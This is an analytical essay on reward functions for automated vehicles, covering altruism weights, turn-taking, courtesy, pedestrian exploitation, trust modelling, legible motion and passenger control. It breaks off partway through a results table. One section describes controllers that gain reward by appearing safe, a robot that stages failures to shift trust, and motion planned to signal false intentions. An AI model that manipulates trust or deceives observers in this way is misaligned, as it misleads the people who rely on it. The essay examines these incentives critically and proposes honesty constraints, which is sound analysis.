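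The study also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that an automated vehicle could likewise become more competitive when it merges, or that a user could set its angle. Accurate predictions of how people merge do not justify either suggestion, because they do not establish how a vehicle should treat other drivers. A passenger who sets the angle is also deciding how much other people's time is worth.

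### Why a fixed angle is not reciprocity

The formula gives a car a fixed degree of altruism, regardless of how other drivers have behaved. A car at 45° makes room both for a driver who has just let it in and for one who has just cut it off, as long as the other driver gains more than the car loses. The psychological test behind the measure also leaves out past behavior. In *Alexithymic But Not Autistic Traits Impair Prosocial Behavior*, for instance, participants made six choices about how to divide payoffs between themselves and another, anonymous participant, and had no earlier conduct to respond to.

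One way to add reciprocity is to let the angle depend on how others have behaved:

$$\varphi = 35° + 10° \times m$$

Here m is a memory of recent encounters, calculated as the average of +1 for each time another driver made room for the car and −1 for each refusal. The numbers are invented. If two drivers made room and two refused, m is 0, the angle is 35°, and the car yields in the merge because the angle is above the threshold. If one made room and three refused, m is −0.5, the angle falls to 30°, and the car goes first.

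This car usually reciprocates toward the wrong person. Strangers in traffic seldom meet twice, so the driver who suffers for the three refusals is almost certainly not one of the drivers who refused. Limiting the car's memory to past encounters with the driver in front would avoid this, but that memory would usually be empty.

Taking turns is a better model for strangers. It needs a memory of only one fact, which lane sent the last vehicle through, and a penalty q:

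$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}} - q\,b$$

b is 1 if the car goes when it is the other lane's turn, or gives way when it is its own turn, and 0 otherwise. (The fact has to be part of the state, because a reward function can only use what the state records.) Take a car at 45° that meets a queue of twenty merging drivers. Without the penalty, the calculation comes out the same for each of them, so the car lets in all twenty and loses a minute. Now suppose that q = 2 and the other lane has the first turn. Yielding to the first driver changes g by 1.4 + 2 = 3.4, because the car avoids the penalty for going out of turn, so it yields. For the second, yielding would change g by 1.4 − 2 = −0.6, so it goes.

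The penalty can produce turn-taking even without altruism. An egoistic car loses 3 by yielding, so it takes turns whenever the penalty q is more than 3. Reciprocity is therefore a separate value that needs its own term, and engineers cannot produce it by adjusting the angle.

### Many vehicles at once

So far, the merge example has involved only the car and the merging driver. If one driver behind the car also loses 3 seconds when it yields, the other road users together gain only 2 seconds, and the car yields only if its angle is above 56°. If two drivers behind it each lose 3 seconds, the others lose more than they gain, so no angle between 0° and 90° makes the car yield. A car that counts only the merging driver's time will yield more readily and delay the drivers behind it.

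Researchers who train several automated vehicles together usually include everyone nearby in the reward. In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), the second term of the reward covers the other vehicles as a group. Neither a purely egoistic nor a purely altruistic weighting gave the best result for traffic as a whole. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that automated cars should make room in a highway merge because people vary widely in how altruistic they are, so a merging vehicle cannot rely on them. That makes sense as a way to keep traffic moving, but it is close to the opposite of reciprocity, since the automated cars give way because others might not.

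The Coexistence Project, which studies traffic shared by human drivers and automated vehicles, defines six kinds of behaviour by the weights they put on travel times. A "social" vehicle gives a weight of 0.5 to its own travel time and 0.5 to everyone's. A "competitive" one gives 2 to its own and −1 to that of the human drivers, so it gains when they are delayed. A "collaborative" vehicle divides its weight between itself and the other automated vehicles. Collaborative vehicles deserve attention from regulators, because a company could describe its fleet as cooperative while its cars made room only for one another. All six kinds use fixed weights, so none responds to how others have behaved.

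### Courtesy terms

A courtesy term is narrower than altruism. It adds a cost for inconvenience that the car itself causes. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed it because better planning was making automated cars more aggressive. A planner that can predict that people will brake for it learns that it can cut in front of them. Their cost function is

$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max(0,\; C_{\text{human}} - C_{\text{alt}})$$

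C_human is the other driver's cost under the car's plan, C_alt is the lowest cost that driver could have had in some alternative situation, and λ is the weight on courtesy. The car gets no reward for lowering the driver's cost below C_alt. Sun and colleagues justify this with the finding that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

The result depends on the alternative. Sun and colleagues consider three, which give different answers in the merge:

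| Alternative | The driver's delay if the car goes first | When the car yields |
|---|---|---|
| The car is not there | 5 seconds more than in the alternative | If λ is above 0.6 |
| The car does everything it can to help | 5 seconds more | If λ is above 0.6 |
| The car carries on as before | No more than in the alternative | Never |

They found the same split in a simulation where a human driver turned right into the path of an automated car. The car slowed down under the first two definitions and went first under the third. Choosing an alternative means deciding who has a prior claim to the space. That is a question for traffic law or custom, and no value of λ can correct a wrong answer.

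In the other simulations, a more courteous car left a larger gap when it changed lanes, or moved in behind the human driver if that driver was going fast enough. It also waited in the middle of an intersection to let an oncoming driver pass before it turned left. The second alternative could lead to odd behavior, such as when an obstruction blocked the car's lane and it had to use the oncoming one. A very courteous car first backed up to hold back the vehicle behind it, so that the oncoming human driver could get through. Sun and colleagues accept that this may not be practical on real roads. It was also discourteous to the vehicle behind, which the cost function left out.

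They then looked for courtesy in human driving. They learned two cost functions from 100 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California, one with the courtesy term and one without, and tested both on another 53 lane changes. The function with the term produced trajectories closer to the real ones. This is compatible with the competitive merging on Highway 101. That comparison was between merging drivers and the drivers behind them, and someone can push harder than the driver behind and still leave that driver some room. Sun and colleagues warn against simply copying the courtesy weight they found, since automated cars perhaps shouldn't drive the way people do.

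*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) measures inconvenience differently, by comparing how the other driver is likely to behave with and without the car present. The reward is highest when there is no difference. This avoids calculating the driver's costs, but it penalises changes the driver welcomes as much as those the driver resents. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) combines courtesy with the angle, multiplying the car's own cost by cos φ and the courtesy term by sin φ. It limits φ to between 0° and 45°, so courtesy never gets more weight than the car's own cost.

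Courtesy terms don't depend on past behavior either, so a driver who has forced their way to the front of the queue is owed as much courtesy as one who has waited.

### The exploitation argument

If a car always yields, other road users have a reason to make it yield. The game of chicken illustrates this. Suppose a pedestrian and a car reach a crossing point at the same time, and each can go or wait. Each cell in the table below gives invented rewards, first for the pedestrian and then for the car's passengers.

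| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | 0, −4 | −1,000, −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −5, −4 | −5, 0 |

The pedestrian and the car each do best to go if the other waits and to wait if the other goes. The pedestrian's choice therefore depends on p, the probability that the car will not yield. Going has an expected reward of −1,000p and waiting has a reward of −5, so the pedestrian goes if p is below 0.5%. If one human driver in a hundred is looking at a phone, it is better to wait. If everyone knows that automated cars always stop, it is better to go every time, and on a busy street the car may hardly move.

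The car has no good strategy in this game, because it could make pedestrians wait only by posing a real risk of hitting them, and no acceptable reward function would allow that. It can go first only while the pedestrian is still on the kerb, and doing so is safe only if it can still stop when the pedestrian steps out.

The stakes are usually lower between drivers. Suppose a driver who pushes in out of turn gains 5 seconds if the car gives way, but loses the equivalent of 10 seconds by braking and dropping back if the car keeps its place. On average, the driver benefits from pushing in only if the car keeps its place less than a third of the time. The car can therefore let most of these drivers in and still remove the incentive, without threatening a crash. It needs to keep its place only when the other driver has room to drop back safely.

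Although two drivers may meet only once, people encounter the same driving software many times. A commuter who has seen fifty driverless taxis give way can predict what the next one will do. Reciprocity can therefore rely on people's memory, even if the cars keep no record of past encounters.

Some of this behaviour is the use of a legal right, as when a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk where cars must yield. Kapania and colleagues report that nine American states and the District of Columbia require drivers to stop for a pedestrian in an uncontrolled crosswalk, while nineteen others require them only to yield. If automated cars make people more confident about using that right, the law already allows for the resulting delay to passengers. The exploitation argument applies to people who take priority when it belongs to someone else.

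### Evidence from the street

Kapania and colleagues write that pedestrians will often take advantage of an overly cautious car or be confused by it. They cite work by Camara and others that models the encounter as a game. The model supports their reasoning but does not establish how often pedestrians behave this way on real streets.

Most accounts from the street come from journalists. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalls that when a driver and a Waymo reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would reliably let the driver go first. Bindley's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a passenger who was stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. These accounts show that people knew the cars were deferential and that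 this delayed passengers, but they don't show how many drivers deliberately took advantage.

*Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024), however, reports that a Washington Post columnist in the same city, San Francisco, recorded more than a dozen Waymos that drove on as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. Pedestrians could not count on the cars to stop, at least at that crosswalk.

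A better test would measure the gaps in traffic that pedestrians accept. Kapania and colleagues cite research in which people usually did not cross when a car was less than 3 seconds away, and nearly always crossed when it was more than 7 seconds away. If pedestrians exploit automated cars, they should accept shorter gaps in front of those cars than in front of human drivers on the same street, and the difference should grow as people get used to the automated cars. Fleet operators already have the sensor data to check this.

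### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo has responded to the problem of passive cars by trying to make them more assertive. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) summarises a San Francisco Chronicle report in which David Margines, a director of product management at the company, said that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what others expect. For instance, the cars had begun to roll forward when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, which is technically against the rules. In December 2025, another Waymo product director, Chris Ludwick, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco.

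Schwarting and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2019, citing an analysis of crashes involving automated vehicles in California. In 57% of those crashes, a human driver rear-ended the automated vehicle, often because it did something the driver did not expect. Predictability is a good reason for a car to go when it has priority, but it doesn't justify taking another road user's turn.

By this standard, the reported changes are mixed. Bindley told NPR that a Waymo that reaches a four-way stop first is now more likely to go first, which is ordinary turn-taking. But she also reported that one set off at a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting for its own turn. *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, describes the writer's ride in a Waymo that nosed into bumper-to-bumper traffic to turn left while other drivers glared.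 Cars that do this depend on other drivers' courtesy without returning it. A higher weight on the car's own progress would produce all three behaviours, whereas the turn-taking penalty would produce only the first.

Pedestrians have less protection than drivers when a car becomes assertive. A man told Bindley he was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. The car may have calculated correctly that he was out of danger, but he had no way of knowing that.

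Waymo's safety figures do not suggest that assertive driving has increased serious crashes. In December 2025, the company claimed that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. It now claims 95% fewer, based on more than 270 million miles driven through June 2026. But these totals combine miles driven before and after the change, and they don't count the times a driver had to brake or a pedestrian had to hurry.

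### Enforcement and norms

Two other replies to the exploitation argument try to change how people behave toward the cars. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* assumes that people exploit the cars by breaking a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. In its virtual-reality experiment, participants delivered pizza across city traffic under varying conditions: the type of vehicle, the urgency of the delivery and the social pressure on the participant. The pressure could come from bystanders who broke the rules, from people whose expectations the participant might want to meet, or from an authority that punished offenders. The design is useful because it separates fear of a collision from fear of disapproval or a fine. But nobody can get hurt in virtual reality, so such an experiment cannot show how often people would take the risk on a street.

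Enforcement could change the pedestrian's choice without making the car dangerous. In the game above, waiting lowers the pedestrian's payoff by 5, so a fine that lowered it by 100 would deter anyone who expected to be fined more than 5% of the time. Police are unlikely to catch that many people unless the cars report them, and a fleet that used its cameras to report pedestrians would create a serious privacy problem. Enforcement also doesn't deter drivers who are inconsiderate but obey the law.

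Norms apply in more of these cases, since many people take turns even when no one would punish them for pushing in. People are less likely to keep doing so with cars that always give way or that take others' turns. A turn-taking term in the reward function avoids both faults, but it should apply only between vehicles. A pedestrian who steps out of turn may be a child or may not have seen the car, and trying to teach that person a lesson could injure them.

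## Trust and transparency

Trust and transparency concern the difference between how safe a vehicle is and how safe people have reason to think it is. One example is the Waymo that surprised a pedestrian as it accelerated.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the vehicle. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) take their definition from John Lee and Katrina See's influential 2004 article on trust in automation, in which people who trust a machine hand it responsibility and accept some risk because they judge it capable of the task. That judgement can be wrong, so trust is distinct from trustworthiness, which is whether the vehicle deserves the reliance. Trust is calibrated when it matches the vehicle's trustworthiness. Suppose a car handles 90 in 100 difficult crossings safely. A driver who expects 60 will keep taking the wheel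 unnecessarily, while a driver who expects 100 will stop watching the road. Sheng and colleagues cite fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot as examples of what too much trust can lead to.

Transparency has three meanings here. A car's motion is transparent if people outside can tell from it what the car is about to do. A car can also explain its decisions to its occupants, for instance with a message that it is slowing because a truck blocks its view. A company can also publish the reward function so that others can inspect the car's objective.

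### Trust as a hidden state

A planner cannot observe a passenger's trust any more than it can see behind a parked truck, so some researchers treat both in the same way. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is a person's trust in a robot, θ, on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust changes after each thing the robot does:

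$$\theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_e\,\theta_t + \beta_e,\ \sigma_e)$$

This is a normal distribution whose mean depends on the old level of trust and on the outcome e, which can be a success, a failure or an intervention by the person. Trust then affects behaviour:

$$b = S(\gamma\theta + \eta), \qquad P(\text{no intervention}) = S\big(b\,r_{\text{success}} + (1-b)\,r_{\text{failure}}\big)$$

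Here b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, the two r's are the rewards for success and failure, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Chen and colleagues estimated the other coefficients from the answers and choices of 222 people online. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, and a failure lowered it more when trust was high.

A robot had to clear a table of three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. It earned 1 for moving a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, and lost 0, 4 or 9 respectively for dropping them. If the person stepped in, the reward was 0. A robot that ignored trust reached for the valuable glass first, and people often stopped it. The robot that modelled trust moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. People intervened on the glass 31% less often in an online experiment with 201 participants, and 71% less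 often in a laboratory experiment with 20 participants and a real robot arm. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots; the benefit came from building some trust before the risky move.

Sheng and colleagues applied the method to an automated car whose driver can take over. They set the reward at 3 if the car handled a pedestrian safely, −9 if it failed to, and 0 if the driver took over, the same values as for the wine glass. A driver who is 90% sure that the car will handle the pedestrian safely therefore leaves it in control with probability S(0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9) = S(1.8), or 86%. That probability falls to 50% for a driver who is 75% sure, and to 14% for one who is 60% sure.

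They fitted the model to the responses of 100 people who watched driving videos online, and it predicted takeovers better than a model without trust. They then used the model to choose a route that took account of trust. This route began with an oncoming truck, the incident that worried people least, and ended with a pedestrian. A comparison route had the same kinds of incident in the opposite order. Twenty-two people tried one route or the other in a driving simulator. Those on the trust-based route took over less often, and their drives earned significantly more reward.

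The car in this study never failed, and restrictions from the university's ethics board kept crashes and near misses out of the online videos. More trust was therefore always better, so the experiment could not show how the planner would respond to a driver who trusted the car too much. Some passengers might also refuse the longer route that the planner chose when Sheng and colleagues put all the weight on trust at the destination rather than on distance.

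Trust can also be part of a requirement. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) models trust as a hidden state and uses a temporal logic that can express conditions on both the robot's position and its belief about trust.

### Proxies and preferences

A car cannot survey pedestrians at the kerb about whether they trust it, so many engineers use proxies such as gentle braking, early slowing and clear gaps. Kapania and colleagues begin their crosswalk study by saying that automated vehicles need society's trust, but in their simulations they measured distances, speeds and accelerations rather than trust.

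A reward built from two such proxies might be

$$r = -w_a \max(0,\ |a| - 2)\; -\; w_g \max(0,\ 4 - d/v)$$

where a is the car's acceleration, d its distance from the crosswalk and v its speed. The first term penalises braking harder than 2 m/s². The second penalises a gap of less than 4 seconds, the average that pedestrians accepted in Kapania and colleagues' simulations.

These two proxies can conflict. A car 40 metres from the crosswalk and travelling at 10 m/s has a gap of 4 seconds. If it brakes steadily at 1.25 m/s², it stops at the crosswalk. But by the time it has slowed to 5 m/s, it is 10 metres away and the gap has shrunk to 2 seconds, so the second term penalises a car that is plainly yielding. To keep the gap at 4 seconds, the car would have to start braking at 2.5 m/s², which the first term penalises.

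Another approach is to learn the reward from pedestrians' preferences. People watch or experience two approaches, A and B, and say which they would rather cross in front of. A standard model gives the probability of choosing A as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights inside R until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. If 80 in 100 people prefer a car that starts braking 1.5 seconds earlier and is otherwise the same, then R(A) − R(B) is ln 4, or 1.39, and each second of earlier braking is worth 0.92. The car's controller can then weigh that number against delay.

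Unlike hand-picked proxies, pedestrians' ratings may reflect concerns the engineers did not think of, although the algorithm can only learn weights for features that somebody has included. The larger problem is that pedestrians cannot see how often a car fails to detect people. If one car overlooks 1 person in 20 and another overlooks 1 in 1,000, but both brake the same way when they detect someone, most people who cross in front of them will rate them equally.

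### Motion that others can read

Legibility is the most developed proxy for transparency in motion. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly work out its goal, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, found that the two can conflict. When a robot arm reaches for one of two neighbouring objects, the direct path is predictable, but for much of the way it could lead to either object. A path that bends away from the wrong object is less efficient but more legible.

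Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, score a trajectory by the probability an observer would give to the true goal G, averaged over the movement:

$$\text{Legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G \mid \text{motion up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

T is the duration, and f makes early clues count most. The probability comes from assuming that the observer expects efficient movement:

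$$P(G \mid \text{motion}) \propto P(G)\, e^{-(C + V_G(\text{now}) - V_G(\text{start}))}$$

C is the cost of the motion so far, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point. The exponent is therefore the size of the detour if G is the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, derive this from Bayes' rule.

A robot that only maximises its legibility score may exaggerate its movements without limit, so Dragan and Srinivasa limited how inefficient the path could be. They call this limit a "trust region", an optimisation term unrelated to trust in the robot. They tested seven limits by showing people a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals. Viewers stopped the video once they felt confident of the goal. In 297 responses, legibility rose as the limit loosened from 0 to 40 and did not improve beyond that.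 In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement and were more confident at 40 than at 0 or 320. At 320, they were more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

A car approaching a crosswalk follows the same path whether it yields or not, so a pedestrian has to judge from its speed whether it is yielding. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 40 metres from the line where it will stop. It can hold its speed for 1.5 seconds and then brake at 2 m/s², or brake at 1.25 m/s² from the start. Suppose also that the pedestrian begins undecided, and that each metre per second the car loses doubles the odds the pedestrian gives to its yielding.

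| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late braking: speed (m/s) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Probability that it is yielding | 50% | 50% | 67% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Early braking: speed (m/s) | 10 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Probability that it is yielding | 50% | 70% | 85% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

Early braking has a legibility score of 0.74 and late braking 0.66, using weights that fall from 6 to 1 across the columns. A pedestrian who steps out at 80% does so after 1.6 seconds if the car brakes early and after 2.5 seconds if it brakes late.

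Early braking may not delay the passengers. If the pedestrian takes 5 seconds to clear the lane, the early-braking car is still rolling at 1.8 m/s when the lane clears. By then the late-braking car has stopped or nearly stopped, and it has to wait another second. This advantage depends on the pedestrian responding to the early braking, which someone looking at a phone will not do.

Kapania and colleagues' rule-based car holds its speed even after a pedestrian has begun to cross, and brakes only at the last point from which it can stop comfortably. At the 4.5 m/s limit in their simulations, that point is about 5 metres before the stopping line. The pedestrian is not in danger, but sees the car approaching without slowing down.

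Slowing too early can also confuse people, who may think a car crawling from 60 metres away has broken down or is looking for an address. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) adds that jitter or abrupt replanning can violate expectations even if the goal is clear. The driver behind the car is a second observer, who may not have noticed the pedestrian and may not expect the car to brake. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes a method for planning motion with several observers in mind, but the method can also make motion clear to some and deliberately obscure to others.

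Some evidence suggests that people trust robots more when their motion is legible. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that legible and predictable motion increased trust and comfort when people worked alongside a robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites later studies with similar results. The 2025 paper also cites studies in which people gave legible robots more informative feedback, which would help in learning a reward function from pedestrians.

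### The incentive to appear safe

If the reward function includes trust, the controller is rewarded for being trusted, whether or not it is reliable. Suppose trust is the probability an occupant assigns to the car handling a pedestrian safely, and reliability is the true probability. The car can reassure the occupant with a confident message, give no message, or warn that it may fail. The table below uses invented trust levels. The trust reward equals the trust level, and the miscalibration penalty is the difference between trust and reliability. The expected outcome uses Sheng and colleagues' rewards and takeover formula.

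| Car's action | Trust afterwards | Miscalibration, reliability 0.9 | Miscalibration, reliability 0.6 | Expected outcome, reliability 0.9 | Expected outcome, reliability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Say nothing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Warn | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

A car rewarded for being trusted always reassures its occupant, because the reward ignores how reliable the car is. If the car is instead penalised when the occupant's trust doesn't match its reliability, it reassures at a reliability of 0.9 and warns at 0.6. Both choices give the better expected outcome. At 0.6, reassuring the occupant makes the expected outcome five to six times worse than warning them, because they leave the car in control 86% of the time instead of 14%.

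Chen and colleagues found the same conflict when they simulated a robot that would drop the wine glass nine times in ten. A policy that maximised trust earned an average of −1.65 over 10,000 runs, while one that maximised performance earned −1.36. Under the second policy, the robot reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it dropped the bottles so that the person would be alarmed enough to take over when it reached for the glass.

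This improves calibration, but it does so dishonestly. A car that staged a small mistake to keep its driver alert would be unacceptable on a public road, even if it prevented crashes. Chen and colleagues' robot arm could not speak, but a car can tell the driver that it has trouble with this kind of crossing.

A penalty for miscalibration has its own weaknesses. It needs an estimate of the car's reliability, and if that estimate is too high, the car will reassure people when it should warn them. The penalty is also symmetrical, so if an occupant's trust is 0.6 and the car's reliability is 0.9, the car could close the gap by driving worse. It therefore seems safest to keep trust in the state, where it helps the planner predict what people will do, and leave it out of the reward. Safety and honest communication can then be constraints. Chen and colleagues' better policy had no reward for trust,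 but it lacked the constraint on honesty.

A car has the opposite incentive with pedestrians, because it may save time by seeming less safe than it is. By holding its speed until the last moment, it can make people wait even though it would have stopped for them. Dragan's thesis extends the mathematics of legibility to deception, for which the planner only has to raise the probability that an observer assigns to a goal other than the real one. A rule against signaling false intentions would slightly delay passengers at some crosswalks.

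### Explanations for occupants

Umbrello and Yampolskiy propose building the decision software around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. At the hidden crosswalk, the belief might be that someone could be behind the truck, the desire to reach the destination without hitting anyone, and the intention to slow to 6 m/s. A separate system handles the braking. Because the software stores its sensor inputs and the resulting beliefs, engineers can find out afterwards what the car chose and why. They acknowledge that this rigid structure leaves no room for learning from experience, so it does not suit a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

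Umbrello and Yampolskiy stress that a given user may not understand a transparent system, and that explanations have to suit the person who receives them. For example, a passenger needs a short sentence early enough to act on, rather than the sequence of the vehicle's beliefs that an investigator needs after a crash.

Chen and colleagues cite research by Wang and others in which a robot's explanations improved both trust and performance in human-robot teams. The improvement in performance is the more important finding, because an explanation can raise trust without helping people judge the machine. For example, two cars might have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and their occupants might start with a trust of 0.7 in each. If explanations raise trust in both cars to 0.85, they will look successful in a survey. Trust in the better car is now nearly right, but people overestimate the worse one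 by 0.25, up from 0.1. Useful explanations would have raised trust in the better car and lowered it in the worse one. Studies of explanations in driverless cars should therefore include a car that sometimes fails, at least in a simulator.

### Publishing the reward function

Publishing a reward function would let outsiders see whether it contains a term for pedestrians and how much weight that term has. A weight of zero is much easier to spot in a published function than by watching the vehicle on the road. But Umbrello and Yampolskiy warn that requiring companies to open all their source code could help people manipulate it and reduce the incentive to innovate. Disclosing data on how particular people travel would also conflict with privacy. Umbrello and Yampolskiy conclude that transparency should be a means to other values, such as safety and trust, and not a goal in itself. The concerns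 about manipulation and innovation apply less to a list of terms and weights than to a complete program, so a regulator could reasonably ask for the list.

Reading the list is not enough to predict how a car will drive, as the crosswalk controller that got stuck behind a parked vehicle shows. Readers can misjudge even a simple formula. In the earlier cost function for approaching a crosswalk, doubling the weight on risk for a car with equal weights lowers its speed only from 7.4 m/s to 5.8 m/s, though a reader might expect the speed to halve.

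Designers therefore need to test whether people understand a reward function. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, classify the forms an explanation can take, propose ways to assess what people have understood, and outline an experiment to compare explanations in settings of varying complexity. Their later work, reviewed in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), separates "feature alignment" from "policy alignment". Roughly, feature alignment concerns what counts in the objective, and policy alignment concerns the resulting behaviour. At the crosswalk, a person could know whether the reward function gives more weight to a second of delay than to a given risk, yet wrongly predict how fast the car will approach. According to the review, researchers do not yet understand well how continuing interaction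 between people and machines affects alignment.

Outsiders can also test a vehicle's objective without reading it. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) develops short tests that compare a robot's actions or preferences with a person's reward function. With the crosswalk cost function, two questions about speed can bound the ratio of the weight on pedestrian risk to the weight on time. The ratio is at least 1.19 if the car chooses 6 m/s over 8 m/s, and at most 3.33 if it chooses 6 m/s over 4 m/s. A regulator could ask every manufacturer the same two questions and compare the answers, even if the companies kept their code secret.

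The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the tester and the robot use the same features. If a car also gives weight to the patience of the driver behind it, its preference for 8 m/s may have nothing to do with the weight it gives to the pedestrian. The answers would also have to come from the software that drives the car, since a company could otherwise prepare good answers for the test.

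## The autonomy of occupants

A passenger may understand why a car is driving slowly and still want it to go faster, take another road or stop. People are autonomous when they govern themselves by their own reasons. In a car, this means they can decide how to travel, have the car act on that decision, and change it later. Bonnefon and colleagues, the expert group that advised the European Commission, ask designers to protect people's ability to make decisions about their movements and pursue their own idea of a good life.

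Occupants can have autonomy without steering. A blind woman who tells a driverless car where to go, which streets to avoid and how gently to brake has a good deal of autonomy, though she never touches the wheel. Autonomy also differs from getting what one prefers. If a car correctly predicts that its passenger likes to go fast, the passenger is satisfied without having decided anything, and has no say when the prediction is wrong. A car can also provide mobility without autonomy. The automated family car planned in Braunschweig would take a child across town, but the parents would choose the destination.

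### Three dimensions

Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, find three dimensions of autonomy in the European report:

- self-determination in driving decisions, such as when to overtake and how much room to leave a cyclist;
- freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, for example by reaching work, friends and medical care;
- influence over public decisions about transport, including the rules for automated vehicles.

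Drivers' freedom to use their own moral judgement can conflict with people's freedom to travel without driving. Santoni de Sio and Fossa regard driving as partly a moral activity, in which a person shows care or recklessness towards others. Software that decides how to treat other road users bypasses the driver's judgement, which is a reason to automate only part of the task. But people who cannot drive because of age or disability, or who want to read during the journey, gain their freedom only if the car needs no driver.

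Settings may not provide both, because occupants of a fully automated car could control the driving only indirectly, and Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt that this would satisfy the first dimension. They are probably right about people who enjoy driving. The doubt is weaker for taxi passengers, who have always controlled the driving indirectly, by asking the driver.

The third dimension also applies to people outside the car. A pedestrian at a crosswalk cannot access the occupant's settings and can influence them only through public rules. Santoni de Sio and Fossa recall an old complaint that officials asked citizens which route a new road should take but never whether they needed the road.

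### Four ways to give occupants a say

| Form | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Lets the occupant change the weights in the reward function | A slider between comfort and speed |
| Command | Switches to a different reward function | "Please stop" |
| Learned style | Estimates the weights from the occupant's behaviour | Following at the distance the owner usually keeps |
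| Override | Carries out the occupant's action instead of the one with the highest return | Pressing the brake |

The first two record what the occupant says, while a learned style is inferred. An override works like a priority order, because the occupant's action takes precedence over the car's, whatever return the car expected from its own. Santoni de Sio and Fossa see a possible threat to autonomy in a speed limiter that a driver cannot override even in an emergency. In a taxi without pedals, an override is only a request, and the car still has to find a safe way to carry it out.

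A trained policy does not change when the reward weights change, so designers who use reinforcement learning have to include the occupant's setting in the state during training or train a separate policy for each command.

### A car that takes commands

Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, chose separate policies. They trained one for fast driving and one for comfortable driving, and both also obey a command to stop. The simulated car drives along a road with one lane in each direction, two sets of traffic lights and a pedestrian crossing. Once a second, it changes its speed by up to 3 m/s or keeps it the same. While the car is within the speed limit, the two rewards are

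$$R_{\text{fast}} = 2f_{\text{TTC}} + 3f_{\text{gap}} + 3\,\frac{v}{v_{\text{lim}}} + R_{\text{rules}} + R_{\text{collision}}$$

$$R_{\text{comfort}} = 2f_{\text{TTC}} + 1.5f_{\text{gap}} + 1.5\,\frac{v}{v_{\text{lim}}} - j^2 + R_{\text{rules}} + R_{\text{collision}}$$

Here v is the car's speed and v_lim is the speed limit. f_TTC penalizes the car when it is less than 2 seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead at current speeds, and the penalty grows without bound as that time approaches zero. f_gap rewards time gaps to the vehicle ahead that are common among human drivers, and it peaks at about 1.3 seconds. The term j is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

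Exceeding the speed limit replaces the speed term with −10. Running a red light, failing to yield at the crossing or stopping for no reason also subtracts 10, a collision subtracts 50, and a correct stop adds 2. These values are the same under both commands, so a passenger's request for speed does not reduce the penalties for breaking the law.

The speed term is a weaker incentive than it appears. On a 1,000-metre road with a limit of 10 m/s, a car at the limit collects 3 points a second for 100 seconds, and a car at half that speed collects 1.5 points a second for 200 seconds, so both get 300. The faster car scores higher only because training discounts each reward by 1% for every second it lies in the future, which reduces the totals to about 190 for the faster car and 130 for the slower one.

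Braoui and colleagues tested each policy in 25 runs, at five levels of traffic.

| Policy | Average speed | Average gap to vehicle ahead | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
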